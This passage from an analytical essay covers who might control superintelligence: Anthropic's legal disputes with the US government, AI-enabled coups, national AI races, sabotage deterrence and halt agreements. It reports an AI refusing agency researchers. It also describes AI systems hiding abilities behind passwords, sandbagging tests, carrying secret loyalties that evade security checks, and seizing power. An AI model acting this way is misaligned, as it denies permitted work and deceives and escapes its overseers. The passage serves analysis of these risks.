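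The two courts also interpreted similar facts differently. The appeals court gave weight to an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had looked at refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. She found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and she saw no sign of malice or even negligence.

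The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer argues for the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. Commanders do need to know whether a tool will work, and that is a good reason to buy from someone else. It doesn't justify cutting a company off from its own suppliers.

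The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The rest of the federal government may keep it. In the California case, the Justice Department conceded that contractors could still use Claude for other work (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases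 since 2018.

The Pentagon had asked to use Claude without restrictions, but it won only the right to do without Claude. It never came close to controlling the company's research. The ruling could still make other companies more cautious. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that if the mere ability to manipulate a product makes its supplier a risk, the government could use the same power against many contractors it dislikes. Every AI developer can manipulate its product because it trains its own models.

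Anthropic had some power over the government too. The Pentagon official Emil Michael complained in March that his department had become dependent on this one provider. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and White House officials then discussed working with the company on it. Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the administration's AI plan, told Reason that Trump does not fight opponents he thinks can hit back. A company close to superintelligence would have even more power over the government, but the government would also have far more reason to take it over.

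### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The other dispute lasted less than three weeks. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive suspending all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

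The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique found only minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find, but it complied. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models.

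About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks in the models and address them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked closely with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

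The government stopped the public use of a leading model within hours, using existing powers and without first going to court. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider how they would establish their users' nationality. The ban on foreign employees may matter even more for the race to superintelligence. AI companies recruit from all over the world, so a lasting ban could slow their research as well as their sales.

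But being able to stop a model does not allow the government to use it. As Anthropic described it, the directive did not give the government the model weights or any say over what the company trained next. The government came closest to control when it allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos while everyone else waited, because it was then deciding who could have the most capable AI. Gold reports that the White House also tried to do this by request, asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said at the time that this should not become the long-term norm.

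### Powers the government has not used

The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers'. Hegseth threatened to use it in February but did not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, whereas the designation treated the company as a threat. Courts have not settled whether the act could force a developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions, let alone hand over the weights.

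A Supreme Court precedent would count against a president who tried to take over a company without such a law. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Court made him return them because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Anthropic cited this case to argue that Trump could not order every agency to drop its products. Lin rejected that argument because the company had not shown that a president clearly lacks such authority. She stopped the agencies from carrying out the order for other reasons, mainly because it punished the company for speech.

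Congress could go further and make superintelligence a government monopoly, as it did with nuclear materials and technology in 1946. The Hindustan Times column predicts something like this if the companies succeed, because their systems might be so powerful that Washington would insist on monopolising them. The Constitution would require the government to pay for any company it took, and OpenAI alone, at its latest reported valuation, would cost more than the United States spent on its military in 2025. The government could spend less by negotiating a partial stake, as it did in August 2025 with about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. Patell and Guest also expect that the government might buy the capabilities it wants from companies that stay independent.

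Law restrains a government only if courts act in time. Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures within a month, but the whole dispute was still unresolved after almost nine months. In that time, at METR's latest rate, the best models would have become able to complete tasks about five times as long. During an intelligence explosion, a president who acted illegally might get what he wanted before a court ruled against him.

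Physical force would be faster. Soldiers who occupied a data centre could seize the current model, but the people who know how to run it safely and build the next one could resign or refuse to help. The government would have to win them over or wait until AI could replace them.

The Chinese leadership faces fewer legal obstacles at home. Chinese courts do not overrule it, and in 2020 regulators halted the record share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. But the leadership can control only companies within its reach, and the developers with the strongest models are American. A mid-sized state has even less reach. It can regulate the offices and data centres on its territory, but a developer can usually move its work elsewhere.

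### Taking power from inside

Every route so far depends on other people doing what the person in charge wants. Even dictators rely on other people today, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a study for Forethought, that advanced AI could remove that dependence. They argue that if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy.

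The study is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, so the danger could arrive before full superintelligence. It identifies three ways in which such AI would make a coup more likely:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- The people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A military robot might pass every security test and still obey its maker over its commander.
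- A few people could have exclusive use of the most dangerous capabilities and build up their power before others could respond.

Forethought considers the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials best placed to attempt a coup. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes a military coup from within existing forces, a private group that builds its own armed force, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle the checks on their power. A president commands an army but depends on AI companies for the system. The head of such a company has no army, so the two would be more dangerous together than either alone.

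Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, undergo audits for secret loyalties, and give several independent parties access to the best systems. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The Pentagon dispute shows how these safeguards can conflict. Buying from several suppliers would address Michael's complaint about dependence on one company and make it harder for any one company to plant a secret loyalty throughout the armed forces. The Pentagon has said it fears that a developer might deliver a "poisoned" model, which is a version of the same danger. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and she noted that the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before using it.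 But such tests may not be enough if the study is right that secret loyalties are hard to find.

Guarding against the government is harder. A soldier can refuse an illegal order, and developers could train a military AI to refuse as well. Yet the appeals court counted the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude as evidence that the company was a supply chain risk. If that ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude any supplier whose models might refuse its orders, even for good reasons. Strict rules within the government for its own use of AI would then matter much more. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to require that all its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", which leaves the law to set the limits. Amodei objected that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

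Safety measures can also increase the danger from exclusive access. Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected partners so that they could repair their software, and the White House wanted to restrict GPT-5.6 in a similar way. Both had sensible reasons, since wide release would also help criminals. But such restrictions leave a few people with dangerous capabilities, and someone outside the group then needs to supervise those people.

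The study is an argument about future systems, and nobody has yet attempted such a coup. Present AI can't replace an army or a civil service, and as long as robots are scarce, plotters will need people with guns. The safeguards are still worth introducing now, because a leader who already had loyal AI could refuse them.

### The doomer's reply

Doomers think nobody will be able to control the first superintelligence, so they see most of the contest to seize it as pointless. If the system has a 95% chance of escaping control, even a group that succeeded in seizing it would have only a 5% chance of controlling it.

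Seizing the system could also make it more likely to escape. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts a coup with AI must trust it with great power and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check, so a misaligned AI could take power for itself. The reader adds that if the AI handed power back to the plotter, that would be a sign alignment had worked. This reasoning is sound, but everyone else would still live under the plotter's rule.

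The reply fails to the extent that people can control the system. Doomers also have a reason to care who holds these positions, because the same people could stop the project. In 2026, the US government took Fable 5 offline in an evening but could not make Anthropic drop two clauses from a contract, which suggests that stopping a system is easier than controlling it.

### Which actors have which route

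In the table, the chief executive runs a leading American developer, and the billionaire has $10 billion and no post at an AI company.

| Actor | Build it first | Own or govern the company | Compel the company | Command it from inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Only with money from Congress and the companies' researchers | Partial stakes by agreement | Strong power to stop a model; untested power to take one over | Yes, if the government or military runs the system |
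| Chinese leadership | Possible, but short of advanced chips | Chinese companies only | Strong over Chinese companies, none over American ones | Yes, if a Chinese project leads |
| Chief executive | Yes, if the company stays ahead | Yes, with enough votes or the board's support | No | Best placed, unless colleagues, auditors or the government intervene |
| Mid-sized state | No | Minority stake | Only offices and data centres on its territory | No |
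| Billionaire | No | About 0.7% of OpenAI | No | No |
| Ordinary person | No | No | Only through votes and public pressure | Only as an employee, and hardly alone |

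## Can a great power race ahead, or stop its rivals by threat?

The governments of the United States and China have options that no company or smaller state has. Either could put its country's chips, money and researchers behind one attempt to build superintelligence first. Either could also threaten to wreck the other's attempt. A government that won the race could then use its system to stop anyone else from building one. All three options could make a catastrophe more likely.

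### A national project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential case for an American race to superintelligence. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

Barnett and Scher describe how a national project could work. The government would take more and more control of AI development at home, either by merging the companies' work or by backing one developer. It would try to keep China behind by restricting exports of advanced chips and protecting model weights and research methods from spies. It would then try to start an intelligence explosion, hoping to turn a small lead into a large one. Finally, it would convert that lead into a decisive strategic advantage and use it to prevent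 dangerous AI development abroad.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. The same share today would be roughly $150 billion, about a fifth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. So a government would add less through its money than through its power to classify companies' research, control what leaves the country, and order competing companies to pool their chips and staff.

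Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He also argued that racing could make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his view that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it, for example by spending extra months on alignment during the intelligence explosion. Washington could then negotiate from strength and oversee international safety rules. This is a serious argument if a race is under way regardless, because a developer whose rival is a week behind could not pause for long without losing its lead.

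The Trump administration has adopted the goal of winning but has not set up such a project. In 2025 it announced that it would pursue "global AI dominance" and remove regulations that stood in the way, and in September 2026 Trump was still saying that whoever wins AI, wins. Yet it has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which seems at odds with that goal. Rendall and colleagues add that the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. That undermines Aschenbrenner's safety argument, since a lead improves safety only if the government wants to use it for that purpose.

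They also doubt that China is racing. The secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are mostly absent, and China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the claim that China is racing for dominance almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. If he is right, an American project meant to beat China to superintelligence could cause China to start racing.

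### MIRI's case against the project

Barnett and Scher, who consider only a halt acceptable, think the US government may well attempt a national project. They object to it mainly because of the risk of losing control of the AI. The project would rush through automated AI research, the stage when people least understand what is happening. Developers need time to notice problems as well as solve them, and in a race they would probably solve only the easiest ones.

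Leaders might accept this danger if they were more afraid of losing the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the present head of AI at Meta, compares this with the first atomic test, which some scientists had worried might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A government that accepted a 10% risk of losing control of its AI would be tolerating a risk about 33,000 times as high.

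A government also has to know how large its lead is before it can spend any of it on safety. AI evaluations are a poor guide because a developer can train a model to hide its abilities from anyone who lacks a password, a model may deliberately do badly on a test, and nobody knows how to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. American officials would also have to estimate China's chip production and smuggling, and the success of its spies. If they estimated the lead at twelve months, give or take eight, they could safely spend only four months on alignment, even if the true lead were much longer. Overestimating the lead would be worse, because they might slow down and lose the race.

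Secrecy would help protect the lead, but companies would lose researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues report that in most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. Removing them would drive talent abroad, and many of the remaining researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Even then, satellites would easily spot a large new facility.

A project that succeeded technically might still end in tyranny. One centralised system under government command would be useful to anyone planning a coup, and a government that won the race might permanently impose its values on the rest of the world. Barnett and Scher also consider the opposite failure, in which people fear such abuse so much that nobody dares to use the system.

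Some of the preparations for a race would still be useful if the government decided to halt instead. Export controls and better security would help to enforce a halt, and one central project would be easier to stop than five companies. The project's leaders could then design the technology that a halt would need. But they would have to recognise the danger in time and give up the prospect of enormous power.

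The case for the project is strongest if alignment takes a few months and the United States has a measurable lead of at least a year. If alignment takes many years, as MIRI expects it may, no plausible lead is long enough.

### Using the first system to stop the others

The winner of a race would still have other projects close behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer was a *pivotal act*, a drastic step that someone takes with the first controllable system so that nobody else can build an uncontrolled one. He argued in 2022 that several others would be able to build a world-destroying AI within about two years of the first developer, because chips are everywhere and research methods keep spreading. One developer's caution would therefore not be enough. If each of ten projects independently had a 10% chance of losing control of its system, the chance that at least one did would be about 65%.

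Yudkowsky thought the act would have to be extreme, and that any AI able to stop every other project in the world would be dangerous to run. His usual example was a system that destroys all the world's advanced AI chips. He meant this as an illustration of the scale required, not as a proposal.

A national project that used its advantage to shut down foreign AI development would be carrying out a pivotal act on behalf of a state. Barnett and Scher suggest that a government that insists on this course would be much safer aiming for one particular strategic capability than building a superintelligence and then looking for a use for it. A less intelligent system would be less likely to escape control. But the capability might be impossible to build, or its use might be too invasive for any government to approve. For example, keeping the world stable afterwards might require AI surveillance of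 other countries.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, objected in 2022 that plans for a pivotal act do harm long before anyone carries them out. A company that intends to force its will on the world gives governments and competitors good reason to treat it as an enemy, so they become less willing to cooperate with it on safety and more eager to overtake or stop it. Its staff also have reason to distrust one another, since a few of them would be deciding for everybody. Critch preferred that many institutions, including governments, bring about the same result openly.

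His objection is even more serious for a state than for a company, because a state's rivals have armies. But somebody still has to stop the tenth project. Yudkowsky now wants governments to do this by agreement before anyone has a superintelligence. No developer would then need to act alone, but the plan depends on governments acting in time.

### How a race could lead to war

A rival that expected the American project to succeed might act before it did. States that expect to become much weaker have sometimes gone to war while they still had a chance of winning. An invented example shows why. Two equally strong powers share something worth 100 units a year for the next ten years, and each would lose 100 units by fighting a war. By next year, one of them will be strong enough to have a 90% chance of winning.

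If the declining power attacks now, it has an even chance of taking all 1,000 units, so the war is worth 500 − 100 = 400 to it. If it waits, its rival can soon stop sharing, so even if the rival hands over the full 100 this year, the declining power gets only 100 in total. It therefore attacks, even though a permanent equal split would give each side 500, because the rising power can't credibly promise to honour that split later. This problem can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other, and Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell's 2006 work on it.

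Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive. In the example, a war in which each side lost more than 400 units would no longer be worth starting. Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and an attack might not destroy the programme. A government also seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But a government that could see its rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

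A race could also cause a war that neither side planned. AI systems are much harder to count and compare than missiles, so two governments could each believe it would win. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its defences. Military AI would leave less time for decisions, and a weaker state might automate part of its nuclear response, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would add to the danger.

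AI could also make war less likely. Rapid growth might give countries less to fight over, and AI could help inspectors monitor arms agreements. Rendall and colleagues accept that the overall effect is very hard to predict. Their argument gives good reason to count war among the risks of a race, but we can't tell from it how likely that war is.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the fear of a rival's breakthrough to keep the peace. They model Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. MAIM would work in four steps:

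1. Detect: intelligence agencies watch rival projects for a bid for dominance, such as a move to fully automated AI research.
2. Threaten: a government makes clear which projects it will not tolerate and how it would respond.
3. Escalate: if the rival continues, the government moves from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and in the last resort to wider hostilities.
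4. Deter: a government that expects this response does not make the attempt, or gives it up.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, because the largest AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect, but they still want governments to maintain it deliberately. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other, and AI powers could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. They could also build the data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might one day inspect a rival's code on site and, to protect its secrets, report only whether it complied.

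For the threat to work, three things have to be true:

- Visibility: each side can recognise a dangerous project early enough.
- Speed: sabotage takes effect before the project succeeds and delays it long enough to matter.
- Resolve: each side would really carry out its threat, and the other believes this.

Governments can detect rival AI projects fairly well as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips in one place, but this would become harder if better methods allowed smaller or scattered projects. An intelligence explosion could also take place in existing data centres that appear to be doing ordinary work. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but poor enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. Inspections could help, but a government would have a great deal to gain from hiding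 a project.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that sabotage would reliably gain even a few months. He expects it to become harder as developers take security seriously and AI systems do more of the work and error checking. Suppose a project needs twelve months of work, each act of sabotage delays it by three months, and the next act takes four months to prepare. After two interruptions, the project still finishes within eighteen months. Sabotage at that rate slows a determined rival but cannot stop it, so deterrence would depend on threatening something worse.

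Resolve is the weakest of the three assumptions. Mowshowitz notes that countries have seldom attacked to prevent a rival from gaining a dangerous weapon, and that North Korea correctly judged that nobody would do enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Superintelligence is also much harder to recognise than a bomb, so a government would always have an excuse to wait.

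The risk of nuclear war that a government should accept to stop a rival's superintelligence project depends on how likely it thinks the project is to lead to disaster. Suppose it thinks that disaster would be as bad for it as a nuclear war. It should attack only if an attack is more likely to prevent the disaster than to start a nuclear war. If it thinks that the project has a 10% chance of leading to disaster and that an attack would work half the time, it should accept at most a 5% risk of nuclear war. If it puts the chance of disaster at 60%, it should accept up to 30%. Governments may become that worried only when the project is nearly finished and they have the least time to stop it.

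Hendrycks and colleagues answer some of these objections. A state could try to shelter its project underground, but they estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because covert methods can do severe damage with little diplomatic fallout. Sabotage is also hard to prove, since a training run can fail for many ordinary reasons.

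But sabotage that can pass for bad luck is a weaker deterrent, because a government that doesn't recognize it loses time without learning that it should stop. If the saboteur claims responsibility, the victim has a reason to retaliate. Once both sides expect hidden attacks, either may blame the other for a failure that was just bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a clear scale of responses, but this would reduce the danger only for attacks that both sides can identify.

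They answer the objection that sabotage only buys time by agreeing that the standoff should be temporary. While it lasts, a country that wants the benefits of better AI has a reason to accept inspections, since these would make its rivals less likely to attack. They argue that states would break an agreement to stop if there were no threat of force. This is the best case for MAIM, because even an imperfect threat of sabotage might bring governments to an agreement.

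Relying on the threat alone would be much riskier. MIRI warns that countries that give up the race for dominance could still build dangerous systems for economic reasons. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of losing control as medium under mutual sabotage, which is lower than under a national project, but they rate the danger of war as high under both. The United States and China can damage each other's projects, but it is doubtful that they could do so in time, and a failed attempt could start a war without preventing superintelligence.

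### Can the leader reassure its rivals?

A leading state could also try to convince rivals that they don't need to attack its AI projects. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" its adversaries, meaning to threaten their survival as countries. They do not assume that AI would make this possible, because a rival could attack merely out of fear that it might.

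A promise is weak reassurance. A country normally keeps its word partly because others can punish it for lying, but a country with overwhelming power would have little to fear from them. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary either. Even a president who made the promise sincerely could change after gaining such power, or be replaced by someone more aggressive.

A government cannot prove its good intentions by spending money. In many disputes, a country can show that it is serious by spending more than a bluffer would. Here, an aggressive government would be willing to spend as much as a peaceful one, because it would gain even more from avoiding an attack while it finished its AI.

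Patell and Guest propose several measures that could work together. The United States could hold regular talks with its rivals, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. That last measure would conflict with current policy, since Hegseth has ordered that Pentagon AI contracts allow any lawful use.

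Other ideas are much more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attack, or systems that shut down important American assets if it struck first. All of these ideas have serious weaknesses. Losing chips that are valuable today might matter little to a country with superintelligence, both sides would try to fool the automatic triggers, and rivals would need proof that the United States had no unrestricted weapons in secret.

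In a 2025 article that Patell and Guest quote, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Even if that is true of complete trust, a rival may need much less to hold back. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50% chance that it would use it to trample China. The chance of disaster is then 15%. If an attack would work half the time, it is worth a nuclear risk of up to 7.5%. Now suppose that American restraint lowers the third figure to 30%. The acceptable nuclear risk falls to 4.5%, and a government that puts the actual risk at 5% no longer has a reason to attack.

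Preparing for a pivotal act would undo much of this, because China could hardly tell an American system able to disable every foreign AI project from one able to disable China's armed forces.

Restraint also does not reassure a rival whose main fear is that the Americans will lose control of their AI. Sharing safety research would help more. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accident on either side would have endangered both. No country would gain if a rival lost control of a superintelligence, so the leader has a similar reason to share what it learns about alignment. It would have to choose carefully what to share, since a method that makes AI more obedient can also make it more useful to an army.

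## Can the United States and China agree to halt or slow down?

The United States and China could also agree to stop. Each would rather win the race than lose it, but neither gains if the race ends with an AI nobody controls. A government that takes this danger seriously may prefer a joint stop to a contest it has an even chance of winning. It has much less reason to stop alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Astral Codex Ten points out that China has an extra reason to want a joint stop, because it is behind and an enforced tie would be better for it than defeat.

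### When a pause is in a country's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine this reasoning with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

The players are two states, and each decides once whether to race or pause. There are three possible results:

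- A state that wins safely gets 1.
- A state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*. The cost *C* can be far greater than 1, since extinction may be much worse than victory is good.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a state that wins after pausing has none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but it is their own judgement, because the surveys don't give that figure directly. Median forecasts of extinction are around 5%, though between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

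Racing makes a state more likely to win. How much more depends on the capability gap (one state's lead in chips, research and wealth) and on how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When uncertainty is high, a small lead counts for less, and so does the speed gained by cutting corners. Depending on these values, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

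- Preemption: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Trust: each prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to race if the other races.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, and the state that is behind races to overtake it.
- Safe Harmony: both pause, because both fear a catastrophe more than defeat.

### A worked case

In this example, two equally capable states compete in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1). Uncertainty is 0.1, the lower of the two values the paper plots, and a catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good (*C* = 3). If both states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the paper's formulas give the racing state an 82% chance. The table shows what each choice is worth to a state.

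| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| Race | 0.327 | −0.025 |

When both race, for example, each state has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's system has an 85% chance of staying under control, which is worth 0.425. Each state also faces a 15% chance of losing 3, so its expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.45 = −0.025.

In the Trust world, each state does better by matching its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. Both would prefer a joint pause, but each has to believe that the other will keep to it. For equally matched states, this holds when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both race, and above it both pause whatever the other does.

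Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. With *C* still at 3, the leader pauses, but the trailing state races, because pausing would leave it only a 12% chance of winning. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, has to reach about 3.6 before the trailing state pauses too. On this model, an American lead makes it easier for the United States to pause and harder for China.

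The model's results depend most on the assumption that a state can pause and still win. In the model, a pausing state still builds superintelligence, with perfect safety but more slowly than a racing state. This is closer to a very careful project than to a moratorium. If pausing meant stopping, a state that paused would always lose to one that raced. Stopping alone would then give up any chance of victory without reducing the 15% risk, so it would not be justified however bad a catastrophe would be.

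A joint stop could still hold. If each state valued a world without superintelligence at 0.5, neither would gain by breaking the agreement once *C* reached about 2.3. If they valued it at 0.25, *C* would have to reach 4. But each state would need to know that the other had stopped, which makes verification the main practical problem.

The result also depends on the 15% figure. Lowering it to 5% raises the minimum cost at which equally matched states can sustain the model's joint pause from 1.6 to 2.9. At 50%, the probability Christiano gives for AI built as fast as possible, almost any cost is enough.

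Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence about the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. Most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Little of it concerns China's leaders, although China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

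### MIRI's off switch and draft agreement

The off switch that Barnett and Scher want would require governments to know where the AI chips are, see what they are being used for, and have the legal authority to stop that use. Governments could build the off switch before deciding whether to use it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, sets out how a halt would work. An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run it, and the two would bring in as many other countries as possible.

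The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, and sets two thresholds:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, it needs neither.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another of that size.

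Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A university laboratory could therefore do small experiments without being monitored, but would find it very hard to carry out a forbidden run.

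Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the monitored chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later reduce the need for inspections.

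The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because better algorithms would let developers make progress without more chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough for governments to interview. Governments could also protect whistleblowers. Approved training runs could use only methods on an agreed list, so a new method would suggest that someone had done secret research.

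Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means, much as under MAIM. The restrictions could end once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that their methods worked for superintelligence, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully.

Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets and that financial markets would suffer. They say the political will does not exist yet, so they propose starting with measures that build transparency and confidence.

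### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a slower build instead of a halt. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation in the form of a scenario, in which the American government makes good decisions and every other country acts in its own interest. Without an agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. With one, it arrives in 2040. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the writing, describes the main steps:

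1. The United States and China take joint control of new chips. The few companies that design or make them sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check this.
2. The two governments locate existing chips. Giant data centres are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest. The scenario estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres that both sides inspect. The monitoring technology would take another one or two years to develop.
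4. They set a ceiling on what AI systems may be able to do, and both countries raise it at the same time. Companies continue to train and sell models below the ceiling, and people everywhere can use them.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans and put millions or billions of such systems to work on alignment and other problems.
6. Around 2040, if they are very certain that the systems are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. People still decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows.

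During the fifth step, safety would depend mainly on security. The data centres' connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything the workers did and report anything suspicious to people. Astral Codex Ten accepts that none of this would contain a true superintelligence.

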